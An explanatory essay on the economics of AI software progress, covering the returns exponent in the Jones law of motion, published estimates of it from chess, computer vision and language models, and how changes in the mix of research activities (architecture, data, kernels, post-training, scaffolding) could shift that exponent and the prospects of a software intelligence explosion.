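# How a Changing Mix of AI Research Could Change the Returns to AI Research

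## What is the returns exponent, and what kinds of research does it summarise?

The returns exponent, which economists write as r, measures how much AI software improves when more research goes into it. If r is 2, software efficiency doubles twice each time research input doubles. If r is 0.5, the same increase in research produces only half a doubling, a gain of about 41%. Forecasters care about r because AI systems now do part of the research that improves AI, and r largely determines whether progress from this feedback loop speeds up or slows down.

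"Software" here has the broad meaning used in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which covers nearly everything except the hardware: the structure of the neural network, the training algorithm, the methods for obtaining good data, small efficiency tweaks, and the tools and instructions that surround a finished model. Software efficiency, written A, is the performance this software gets from a given amount of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines A as doubling when a model can be trained to the same capability with half the computing power. The paper uses GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as one benchmark. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2's text prediction by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

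Research input, written E, is the effective amount of research labour, human and AI, that goes into improving software.

### The law of motion

Most work on the subject links A and E with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to study economic growth. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · E^λ

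The left side is proportional growth, such as 5% a month. On the right, θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The duplication parameter, λ, describes how strongly the pace of progress responds to more research being done at the same time. If λ = 1, doubling the research doubles the pace. If λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times the research, because researchers working side by side test the same ideas or wait for one another's results.

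The difficulty parameter, β, describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β = 1, a team that has doubled software efficiency makes further proportional progress at half its old speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

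So what does a doubling of research input do? At first it multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. The boost then fades, since faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. What remains is a lead in the level of software. Take two laboratories that start level and differ only in that one has twice the research input of the other, year after year. The solution that Erdil and colleagues derive for the equation implies that the larger laboratory's lead approaches a factor of 2^(λ/β), which is λ/β doublings. That ratio is the returns exponent:

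r = λ/β

In practice research input has grown year after year, and this gives a simple way to estimate r. Suppose software efficiency grows at a steady rate. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too. The term A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A, while E^λ grows at λ times the growth rate of E. For the two to cancel,

β × (growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of E)

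and therefore r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. An analyst needs no separate values for λ and β.

In an invented example, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.5. If research input doubles every year, software efficiency doubles every eight months. After two years, research input is 4 times its starting level and software efficiency is 8 times its starting level. Someone who sees only those two increases can recover the exponent by dividing log 8 by log 4, which gives 1.5.

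For the economy as a whole, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 0.75, β = 2.4 and research effort that grows by 4% a year. These values give technological progress of 1.25% a year and an exponent of about 0.31. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues roughly calibrate the return at 1, with algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments all tripling each year. Their measure of research effort is broader than E because it includes computing power as well as labour.

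This shortcut loses information, because many pairs of λ and β have the same ratio. If the invented example had used 0.3 for λ and 0.2 for β, r would still be 1.5, but a sudden doubling of research input would raise the pace by 23% at first, instead of 52%. The shortcut also assumes steady growth, which Cunningham and colleagues do not expect to last if AI begins to drive its own development. They cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

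### Why one is the threshold

While humans do the research, progress continues as long as the workforce keeps growing, whether r is above or below one. Whether r is above one becomes important when AI does all the research, because better software then enlarges the research workforce by itself.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest case. The stock of computing power stays fixed, and research input is proportional to software efficiency: E = cA, where c stands for the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Putting cA in place of E in the law of motion gives

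growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, r is above one and the growth rate rises as software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if they are equal, it stays constant.

The step E = cA needs defending. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, consider two routes to it. If better software makes models cheaper to run, the same chips can run proportionally more AI researchers, and the equation follows directly. If better software makes training more efficient, the AI researchers become more capable but not more numerous. The equation then holds only if effective labour rises in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption that Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable.

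Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double software efficiency, after which the same hardware can run two AI researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2 months, 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, improvements still get harder to find, but the workforce grows faster than the difficulty does. The second doubling then takes 1.5 months, the third takes a little over 1.1, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 8 months. In the law of motion, assuming no duplication of work, r is about 0.63 in the first case and about 1.71 in the second.

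The runaway case, a software intelligence explosion, is self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through software alone, while computing hardware and human labour stay fixed. Tadepalli's exact definition requires each proportional rise in A to raise the growth rate of A by some proportion that does not shrink to zero as A increases, so a temporary acceleration does not count. In the simple law above, this condition reduces to λ > β.

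An exponent above one implies less than the 8-month figure suggests. Taken literally, the equation gives infinite software efficiency at a finite date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this kind of growth also requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to build, progress can be very fast without reaching a vertical asymptote. Physical limits must also push r below one eventually, as Chan and colleagues point out, but nobody knows how far away those limits are.

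Two other objections concern what research needs besides AI labour. Experiments also need computing power, and Epoch AI cautions that the simple model overstates the case for an explosion if better software does not greatly reduce the amount they need. Tadepalli drops the assumption that AI does everything. In his model, some research tasks always remain for humans, and abundant AI labour cannot make up for them. An explosion then requires two returns to each exceed 1: the return in AI labour per unit of computing power, and the return in how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks.

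### Five kinds of research

The law of motion treats research as one activity, but research includes at least five kinds of work, and a single test of an idea looks very different in each.

**Architecture and training methods.** This research changes the structure of the neural network or the procedure that trains it. A typical project replaces standard attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate each word to others in the text, with a variant that needs less computing. *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the AI company Hugging Face built SmolLM3, a small language model. In its main test set-up, the team trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 45 billion tokens (fragments of words). That takes about a day and a half on eight H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, or roughly 290 chip-hours. The team changes one thing per trial, then compares the training loss (the model's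 error in predicting text) and scores on sets of test questions.

The compute used in trials adds up. Hugging Face ran more than 100 trials for SmolLM3, using 115,200 chip-hours, about 42% as much as the main training run. In the company's experience, developers can safely reject a change that makes a small model worse, but they need to train further with a change that improves it, for long enough to show that the gain will carry over to a larger model. The developers of Kimi K2, a model with 1 trillion parameters, could not run every trial at full size, so they used a 3-billion-parameter model for some.

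**Data.** Data researchers choose, clean, mix and generate the material that a model learns from. They might test, for example, how much computer code to include; the standard mix in the SmolLM3 trials was 70% educational web text, 20% Python code and 10% mathematics. A data trial can use the same set-up as an architecture trial, with the network fixed and the data varied, so it costs about as much and takes about as long. Scoring is harder, because a lower loss may not mean a more capable model. A model trained on Wikipedia reaches a lower loss than one trained on ordinary web pages because encyclopedia text is easier to predict. The SmolLM3 team therefore had to rely on test questions, and to save time it used only 1,000 from each large set, which made the scores somewhat noisier.

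A **kernel** is low-level code that runs a model's basic calculations on a chip. An engineer might rewrite the attention calculation so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory. The engineer then compiles the new version, checks that its output matches the old version's, and times both. These steps usually take minutes on one chip. The score is the speed-up, which a computer can measure without human judgement.

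**Post-training** is the further training developers give a model after its long initial run, so that it follows instructions, reasons through problems or behaves in a certain way. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes a complete small-scale project with four successive stages, ending with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and gets a reward for good answers. All four stages ran on a single machine with eight A100s, an older Nvidia chip. Trials at that scale typically take hours or days, but reinforcement learning for a leading model can take far more computing power. How easily researchers can score a trial depends on the skill being trained. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, but scoring helpfulness or good judgement requires human raters, or another model in their place.

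**Scaffolding** is the software around a trained model that gives it tools, memory and a way to work in steps. A project might connect a model to a web browser, or chain several models together into an agent. A trial involves no training, so it only requires running the model on a set of tasks with the old scaffolding and again with the new. That can take minutes for short tasks and many hours for long ones. The score is the share of tasks the agent completes.

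The times for kernels, post-training and scaffolding are order-of-magnitude estimates based on the procedure, whereas Hugging Face's are records of an actual project. Even allowing for this, the times vary widely. Forethought also says that fine-tuning, scaffolding and prompting generally do not need much computing power, and suggests that research could shift towards them if chips became scarce.

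Fast-feedback research is research whose trials use little compute, finish quickly and produce an automatic score. Kernel work is the clearest example, but each of the five activities includes some. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy set an AI agent to improve the training of a small language model. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together cut the training time of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Each trial trained a model for five minutes on one chip, according to the company SkyPilot, and the agent kept each change that lowered the loss. Hugging Face's research was also on training methods, but it needed a day and a half per trial, and one trial used as much chip time as about 3,500 of Karpathy's.

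SkyPilot then gave the agent 16 chips instead of one. The agent reached the same result in about 8 hours, compared with an estimated 72 hours running one trial at a time. It was therefore about nine times faster with 16 times the capacity. A λ below one describes this kind of shortfall, but one project is not enough to estimate λ for AI research in general.

Karpathy expects the method to work for any measure that is "reasonably efficient to evaluate", including measures that can be approximated with a smaller network. Such approximations are useful only if the smaller network's results carry over to the larger one, which was a problem in Hugging Face's own small trials. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to give a bigger boost to research whose results take few resources to check, such as making models run more efficiently, than to research whose results take many, such as designing architectures.

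If AI helps some research activities more than others, the research mix, meaning the share of research input that goes to each activity, is likely to change. There is little reason to think that these activities have equal returns. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed, as Cunningham and colleagues note, while other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude. The usual estimates of r compare a single series for research input with a single series for software efficiency, and most of them, according to Chan and colleagues, leave out gains from post-training and scaffolding. The resulting exponent reflects the research mix during the years the data cover, so it may not hold if the mix changes.

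## What did the published estimates of the exponent measure?

Central estimates of r for AI software mostly lie between 0.8 and 2, and most of their ranges include the threshold of one. The estimates are based on very different measurements: the rating of a chess program, the computing power needed to train an image classifier, and the price of running a language model. Each measurement reflects gains from some of the five research activities but not others.

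### Chess and image recognition

The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each change raises the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Erdil and colleagues convert these gains into software efficiency, using Stockfish's own figures for how much strength extra computing time adds. On their scale, a gain of about 99 points is one doubling of efficiency, which means the new version plays as well as the old one would with twice the computing time. They measure research input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes. The data run from 2013 to 2024 and give an r of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

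This output covers the chess equivalents of architecture and kernel work, since better search methods and faster code both raise the rating. Stockfish has nothing that corresponds to post-training or scaffolding. The input, the number of Stockfish tests, matches the output closely but not perfectly. Efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers introduced neural-network methods, which drew on years of research that the test count leaves out.

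Erdil and colleagues had far less data on other software. They studied computer vision, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true) and linear programming (a method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints). For each field, they measured output as a single average growth rate over several years, and input as the number of different authors who had published relevant work. They started with a broad range of plausible exponents and used the growth rate to narrow it. Forethought reports their central estimates as 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning, 3.5 for SAT solvers and 1.1 for linear programming. None exceeds one by a statistically significant margin, and one data point per field is too little to check whether the law of motion fits.

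The computer vision estimate, which later work relies on heavily, covers 2012 to 2022, and its 5th to 95th percentiles run from 0.8 to 2.4. The output it uses is training efficiency, meaning how much less computing power developers need to train a model to a fixed accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Better architectures and training methods raise this measure, and so does some data work, such as getting more out of the same photographs. Faster kernels do not raise it, because it counts arithmetic operations, and a faster kernel performs the same operations in less time. Anything developers do to a model after training it also leaves the measure unchanged.

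The reinforcement learning figure measures output as sample efficiency, which is how much practice a system needs to reach a given score at Atari video games. A method that halved the practice would count as doubling sample efficiency even if it also doubled the computing power used per game. The systems learn the games from scratch, so the figure is weak evidence about the reinforcement learning that developers now use in post-training.

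Epoch AI, the research group behind the paper, gives chess the most weight as a guide to AI research because the chess data are best. Forethought gives computer vision the most weight because it is closest to modern AI. Both reasons are sensible, but the estimates for the two domains fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

### From a measured 1.4 to a judged 1.2

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's March 2025 report, added a rough estimate of r for algorithms of every kind. The median algorithm improved by 28% a year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. This gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson warn against relying on it.

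They then used their judgement to make two corrections. Post-training, scaffolding and techniques that make a model generate text faster multiply the gains from better training, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. New capabilities might raise it by another factor of two. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4, which they lowered to 0.5 to 2 to account for computing hardware staying fixed. Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates lists only the 1 to 4 range.

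Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, starts from the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and applies the corrections one at a time. A developer can use a doubling of training efficiency to get a more capable model instead of a cheaper one. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that this is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2, which raises r to 2.8. Multiplying by a further 1.45 for post-training, scaffolding and prompting raises it to about 4.

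The remaining corrections all lower r. Davidson and Houlden reduce it to 3 because experiment compute grew throughout the historical period but stays constant in the scenario they model. Researchers could also then look for algorithms that work only on larger hardware than anyone had used before, and fixed hardware removes that source of easy gains. To estimate the size of those gains, Davidson and Houlden use an OpenAI study of ImageNet that holds the level of capability fixed. Efficiency doubles every 16 months in that study, against 9 months in Epoch AI's, so they multiply 3 by 9/16 and get 1.7.

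The last step, from 1.7 to 1.2, is based on a comparison with other fields. Returns diminish faster in most of them than in software, and Epoch AI puts r at about 0.25 for the whole American economy. Davidson and Houlden therefore suggest that software may come to resemble the average field. They assume that software can improve tenfold about ten more times before it reaches its limits, and that r falls in a straight line to zero as it does, losing 0.17 with each tenfold gain. Three such gains by 2030 would lower r by about 0.5.

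The straight line is a guess, and its authors say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse long before software reaches its limits if later improvements need enormous experiments, or they might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of those limits. A technology can also evidently improve for decades without its returns falling to the average. Eth and Davidson put the historical r at about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though they suspect both figures are somewhat high.

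Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2, with a range from a third of that (0.4) to three times that (3.6). The central value is close to the original 1.4 only because the upward corrections, which nearly triple the estimate, and the downward corrections almost cancel, so it doesn't independently confirm the computer vision result. It accounts for post-training and scaffolding only through a multiplier that Davidson and Houlden chose.

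### Estimates for language models

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated the exponent separately for three fields. Tadepalli lists their central values as 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09) and 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21). For reinforcement learning, the range is 0.38 to 2.71. Chan and colleagues place all three central values between 1.2 and 1.9. Ho and Whitfill's adjustment for computing power, which is not included in these figures, lowers all of them.

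The input again comes from the research literature, and Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of unique authors who have published in a field. The output is again an average growth rate. The best-known rate for language models comes from a study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023, which found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed performance in initial training halved every 8.4 months. That trend reflects changes in architecture, training methods and data, but not post-training or scaffolding, and Chan and colleagues note that including those two could raise r.

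### Training efficiency in place of running efficiency

Most estimates use training efficiency. The size of an automated research workforce is most directly tied to inference efficiency, the performance a trained model gives for the computing power it uses when running. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody knows how similar the returns are under the two measures.

Davidson and Houlden convert the estimate of r for training models into one for running them. The cost of training a model depends on both its size and the amount of training data, but the cost of running it depends mainly on its size. Suppose a better method cuts the cost of training a model to a given performance by three quarters. The running cost halves if the method halves both model size and data, and falls by three quarters if the whole saving comes from a smaller model. An r of 1.4 for training therefore becomes an r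 between 0.7 and 1.4 for running. Davidson and Houlden take a value of about 1, then raise it to between 1 and 2 for techniques that specifically make models cheaper to run, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely or training a small model to imitate a large one.

The historical evidence is mixed on whether training and running efficiency improve at the same rate. OpenAI found similar rates in image recognition, where running efficiency doubled every 15 months from 2012 to 2017 and training efficiency doubled every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. For language models, Eth and Davidson cite estimates that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, while the cost of running a model halved every 3.6 months. If research input grew equally fast in both cases, the second figure would imply an exponent 2.2 times as high as the first. But some of the gap doesn't come from software, because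 the running costs are market prices, which also fall when hardware gets cheaper or sellers accept lower profits.

Tadepalli tries to measure inference efficiency directly. The main series tracks the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Tadepalli infers this from the prices of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, after removing the effect of better hardware. Between April 2024 and November 2025, efficiency rose by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. This measure has the widest coverage of any here, because better kernels, data and post-training can all help a cheaper model reach the score. Only scaffolding is largely absent.

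The running-cost series is short and covers few models, so Tadepalli pools it with three measures of training efficiency, which lowers the growth to a factor of 2.5 a year. The input, staff numbers at leading laboratories, has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since late 2022. Dividing the logarithm of the first factor by that of the second gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. With the same staff growth, the running-cost series alone would give an r of about 1.36, and the lowest of the four measures, which includes only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would give about 0.1.

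In the table, the ranges for Eth and Davidson and for Davidson and Houlden reflect judgement. The other ranges are 90% or 95% statistical intervals.

| Estimate | Output | Input | r (range) | Activities the output can register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Playing strength as computing time saved, 2013–2024 | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (0.53–1.12) | Chess equivalents of architecture and kernels |
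| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | Training efficiency, 2012–2022 | Unique authors | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) | Architecture and training methods, some data |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | Practice needed at Atari games, average rate | Unique authors | 1.6 | Training methods |
| Eth and Davidson | Several efficiency series, then judgement | Mostly numbers of researchers | 1–4, or 0.5–2 with fixed hardware | Mainly architecture and training methods; post-training and scaffolding by judgement |
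| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision result, then judgement | Unique authors | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | Architecture and training methods, some data; post-training and scaffolding by judgement |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Average efficiency growth | Published research | 1.26 (0.73–2.09) | Architecture and training methods, some data |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Average efficiency growth | Published research | 1.89 (1.07–3.21) | Architecture and training methods, data |
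| Ho and Whitfill, reinforcement learning | Average efficiency growth | Published research | Between 1.2 and 1.9 (0.38–2.71) | Training methods |
| Tadepalli | Running efficiency, 2024–2025, pooled with training efficiency | Laboratory staff since late 2022 | 1.07 (0.45–2.52) | All but scaffolding in the running-cost series |

The rows are not fully independent. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on Erdil and colleagues' result for computer vision, Davidson and Houlden start from that result, and Tadepalli's pool includes the growth rate of efficiency in the same field. The rough agreement among the rows is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among nine independent measurements would be.

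### Output from some activities, input from others

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated research returns across many industries. According to Erdil and colleagues, Bloom's team wanted to include the falling price of light but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed, and they could not construct a research series that covered the relevant work. Estimates for AI have the same problem. A count of staff at an AI company includes people who work on post-training and scaffolding, which barely affect training efficiency. A count of authors in language research leaves out the computer vision researchers who developed residual connections, a network design that language models now use.

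An invented example shows how this biases r. Over a period of steady growth, total research input rises 16-fold, or four doublings. Better architectures, training methods and data raise efficiency 8-fold, or three doublings. Post-training and scaffolding raise it another 4-fold, or two more doublings. Software efficiency as a whole therefore doubles five times, so the true exponent is 5/4, or 1.25.

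An analyst who measures only training efficiency but counts every researcher gets 3/4, or 0.75, which makes progress that could sustain itself appear to fizzle out. A second analyst uses the same output but counts only the authors in one academic field, whose number has grown 4-fold, or two doublings. This analyst gets 3/2, or 1.5, which is too high. The narrow output measure lowers the estimate, but the number of authors grew more slowly than the number of researchers, and this raises the estimate by more.

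The growth of the group left out affects the estimate, but its size does not. If the first analyst had missed half the researchers at the start and half at the end, the count would still have grown 16-fold and the estimate would still be 0.75. This is why Chan and colleagues say that the choice of input could bias r either way. Erdil and colleagues add that in a new field a narrow count often grows much faster than a broad one, because it starts from a lower base. In that case, the narrow count makes r too low.

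For language models, Ho and Whitfill estimate an r of 1.89, using published research as the input. Halving the computing power needed for initial training every 8.4 months is an efficiency gain of about 2.7 times a year, and combining that with Tadepalli's figure for laboratory staff gives an r of only about 1.15. The periods and statistical methods also differ, so the choice of input may not explain the whole gap. But whom the analyst counts could explain much of the difference between an r well above the threshold and one slightly above it.

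In principle, researchers could choose between measures of research input by testing which one best predicts progress. Erdil and colleagues tried a version of this test for the US economy, using annual data from 1948 to 2014. Research and productivity had risen so closely together that the 67 years of data carried about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as 3 independent observations would. The team could not reject the hypothesis that measured research had no effect on productivity. For most AI software, the only data available is a single average growth rate, which is too little to run the test.

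## How do the returns of several activities combine into one exponent?

A single exponent can stand for several kinds of research only if something is known about how their results fit together. To compare the possibilities, give each activity its own efficiency, A_i, its own research input, E_i, and its own law of motion:

growth rate of A_i = θ_i · A_i^(−β_i) · E_i^(λ_i)

The subscript i marks the activity, so one set of values might describe kernel work and another might describe architecture work. Each activity has its own exponent, r_i = λ_i/β_i.

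The aggregate exponent depends on how the separate efficiencies combine into A, the software's overall efficiency. Gains from different activities may multiply. One activity may be able to replace another, or every activity may be indispensable. All of them may also add to a single stock of improvements, which gets harder for everyone to extend as it grows. Except where a source is named, the results below are derivations from the law of motion, not published findings. The exponents in the examples are invented, and most examples use two activities with exponents of 0.4 and 0.8.

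### Gains that multiply

Suppose a new architecture halves the number of operations needed to train a model, and a new kernel halves the chip time each operation takes. Together they cut the cost to a quarter, whichever came first. Overall efficiency is then a product:

A = A_1 × A_2 × …

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. In steady growth, each activity's efficiency grows at r_i times the growth rate of its own input, for the same reason as in the single-activity case. If the research mix is constant, every activity's input grows as fast as the total. The aggregate exponent is therefore the sum:

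r = r_1 + r_2 + …

In the example, r is 1.2. A doubling of all research yields 0.4 of a doubling from one activity and 0.8 from the other.

Under this rule, each activity's exponent is smaller than the aggregate exponent, and dividing the research into more activities makes each exponent smaller still. If the five activities contributed equally to Davidson and Houlden's central value of 1.2, each would have an exponent of 0.24. A measured exponent of 0.24 for kernels would therefore not suggest that kernel work lowers the total.

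A more general version gives each activity a weight, so that A = A_1^(w_1) × A_2^(w_2) × … and r = w_1r_1 + w_2r_2 + …. If the weights sum to one, r is a weighted average of the individual activities' returns. With equal weights, r in the example is 0.6 instead of 1.2, which puts it on the other side of the threshold.

The right weights depend on the units used to measure each activity's gains. Doubling data quality, on some scale, might save much less than half of the training compute, and the weight converts the gain in quality into a saving in compute. If an analyst has already expressed each activity's gains as savings in total computing power, the exponents should be added without weights.

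**If the mix is constant, its proportions don't affect r.** Let s_i be an activity's input share, so that E_i = s_iE. In steady growth, A_i is proportional to (s_iE)^(r_i). The share changes the constant in front of E but not E's exponent. A laboratory that splits its research 90:10 has the same exponent, 1.2, as one that splits it 10:90.

The laboratories' software differs in level but improves at the same pace. The best constant split is proportional to the exponents, here one third and two thirds. It keeps software about 7% more efficient at every date than an even split would.

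A moving mix does change the exponent that an analyst would measure. Suppose total research rises 16-fold, or four doublings, while the activity with the exponent of 0.8 goes from 20% of the total to 80%. Its input doubles six times, and the other activity's input doubles twice. Ignoring the delay before new research takes full effect, software efficiency rises by 6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4 = 5.6 doublings. The measured exponent is 5.6/4, or 1.4. The opposite shift would give 1.0. In general,

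measured r = sum of r_i + sum of [r_i × (growth rate of s_i) / (growth rate of E)]

When the shares stop moving, the second sum is zero and r returns to 1.2. The shift has added a one-time gain of 0.8 of a doubling, so it also affects the measured exponent less over longer periods. Over 16 doublings of input, the measured exponent would be 1.25. Such a shift cannot continue indefinitely, because no share can exceed 100%.

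A small shift in the mix hardly changes the measured exponent when the mix starts close to the best split, because the loss in one activity nearly cancels the gain in the other. The effect is large only when the mix starts far from the best split.

Cunningham and colleagues measure growth in research effort by weighting the growth of each input (researchers, experiment compute and the compute that runs AI researchers) by its share of spending. The same index, applied to activities, would weight each one correctly only if spending were proportional to the exponents. Otherwise the index would miss part of the effect of a shift in the mix, and that part would appear as a change in r.

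### Activities that replace or limit one another

Some activities offer alternative routes to the same result. Developers might get a model to plan long tasks through post-training, or write scaffolding that does the planning for it. A simple way to represent substitutes of this kind is to add the efficiencies:

A = A_1 + A_2

The aggregate exponent is then an average of the separate exponents, weighted by each activity's share of A. As research grows, the activity with the higher exponent takes a larger share. In the example, with equal shares at the start, r is 0.60. It rises to 0.69 after a tenfold increase in research input and 0.75 after a hundredfold increase. It gets close to the higher exponent, 0.8, only after a very large increase.

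Complements behave in the opposite way. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose computing costs add up:

1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2

Suppose generating training data accounts for half the cost of producing a model, and the training itself accounts for the other half. Even if data generation became free, the total cost would only halve. The aggregate exponent is again an average, but the weights are now shares of cost. The activity that improves more slowly takes up a growing share of the cost, which pulls the average toward its exponent. If the two exponents are 0.8 and 0.4 and the costs start out equal, r falls from 0.60 to 0.51 after a tenfold increase in research and to 0.45 after a hundredfold increase. With further increases, it approaches the lower exponent, 0.4.

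Economists have seen this pattern in whole economies. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) discuss William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as agriculture, often shrink as a share of the economy while slower sectors expand. Growth may then depend less on what people do well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

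*Capital Deepening and Non-Balanced Economic Growth* (Acemoglu and Guerrieri, 2006) gives a formal version with two sectors, one of which uses more capital relative to labour. Because capital accumulates faster than the workforce grows, output rises faster in the capital-intensive sector. That sector comes to dominate the economy if the two sectors' products are good substitutes, but if they are complements, the slower sector determines the long-run growth rate.

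Both results assume similar technological progress in the two sectors, which grow at different rates because of capital rather than research returns. But whenever two components grow at different rates, the same arithmetic determines which one governs the total.

A laboratory would shift research towards an activity that held back the rest. In the extreme case, overall software efficiency equals the lower of A_1 and A_2. If the two start level with research split evenly, and total research then rises tenfold, the laboratory can keep them level by giving 80% of its research to the slower activity. Software efficiency triples, whereas an even split would have raised it only 2.5-fold. But little research is then left to reallocate to the slower activity. By that point r has fallen to 0.44, and it continues towards 0.4.

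Acemoglu and Guerrieri find a similar limit in their model. As the fast sector's products get cheaper, labour and capital move to the slow sector, but never enough to make the two sectors grow at the same rate. If the sectors did grow at the same rate, the fall in price that causes the move would not happen. This account fits American data from 1947 to 2004, in which employment grew faster in the less capital-intensive industries while output grew faster in the more capital-intensive ones.

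In AI research, a rising input share is therefore ambiguous evidence. Research may flow into an activity because its returns are high or because it has become the bottleneck. Acemoglu and Guerrieri also find that, with complements, an economy typically approaches its long-run growth rate slowly. A bottleneck could therefore lower the aggregate exponent for years while the historical average showed little sign of the decline.

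### One shared stock of improvements

In the rules so far, each activity uses up only its own easy improvements. A better kernel does not make the next architecture harder to find. The standard estimates instead treat software as one stock, and several activities can feed that stock at once:

growth rate of A = θ_1 · A^(−β_1) · E_1^(λ_1) + θ_2 · A^(−β_2) · E_2^(λ_2) + …

Each term is one activity's contribution to current progress. Let c_i be its contribution share, the term divided by the total. If all research inputs rise by 1%, the term for activity i rises by λ_i%, and total progress rises by the average of the λ values, weighted by contribution. In the same way, a 1% rise in A lowers progress by the weighted average of the β values. The exponent at that moment is the ratio of the two averages:

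r = (c_1λ_1 + c_2λ_2 + …) / (c_1β_1 + c_2β_2 + …)

The combined exponent r is the average λ divided by the average β, not the average of the separate exponents. Suppose one activity has λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, an exponent of 2, and another has λ = 0.3 and β = 0.6, an exponent of 0.5. If they contribute equally, λ and β both average 0.45, so r is 1, whereas the average of the two exponents is 1.25.

With a shared stock, the aggregate can change even if the input shares never do. As total research grows, activities with a high λ respond more strongly, so their contribution shares rise. For a small increase in the natural logarithm of E, c_i changes by c_i × (λ_i − mean λ) per unit of the increase. Multiplying each of these changes by λ_i and adding them up gives

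rate at which mean λ rises with log E = c_1(λ_1 − mean λ)² + c_2(λ_2 − mean λ)² + …

The right side is the contribution-weighted variance of λ across activities, so the mean rises faster when the activities differ more in λ. The formula is exact if A is held fixed or if all activities have the same β.

If two activities have λ values of 0.4 and 0.8, the same β, and equal initial contributions, the mean λ is 0.60 and the variance is 0.04. A tenfold increase in research raises the natural logarithm of E by 2.3, so the formula gives a rise in the mean of about 0.09. The exact mean is 0.69 after a tenfold increase and 0.75 after a hundredfold increase. The second tenfold increase raises the mean less because the activity with the higher λ already makes most of the progress, which reduces the variance.

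If β is 0.65 for both activities, the aggregate exponent rises from 0.92 to 1.06 and then 1.15. It crosses the threshold without any change in the research mix or in the returns to either activity.

When β differs too, growth in A also shifts contributions away from the activities whose improvements get harder fastest. Near steady growth, the two effects together produce a proportional rise in r, per unit of log E, equal to the variance of (λ_i − r · β_i) divided by the mean λ. Because a variance cannot be negative, r cannot fall when input shares are constant, and it stays the same only if every activity has the same exponent. In the long run, the highest exponent dominates, as it does with substitutes. If β is 1 for every activity, the shared stock and the sum of separate efficiencies give the same equation.

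A change in the input shares also has a more lasting effect here than when gains multiply. Suppose the laboratory in the example moves from an even split to 20:80 in favour of the activity with the higher λ. That activity's contribution share rises from 50% to 68%, and the mean λ rises from 0.60 to 0.67. With β at 0.65, r rises from 0.92 to 1.03 and stays there when the mix stops changing.

Which rule fits AI software is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between pairs of activities. Gains from better kernels and better architectures come close to multiplying. But a new architecture may also make old kernels useless and give kernel engineers new easy gains, and none of the four rules includes this effect.

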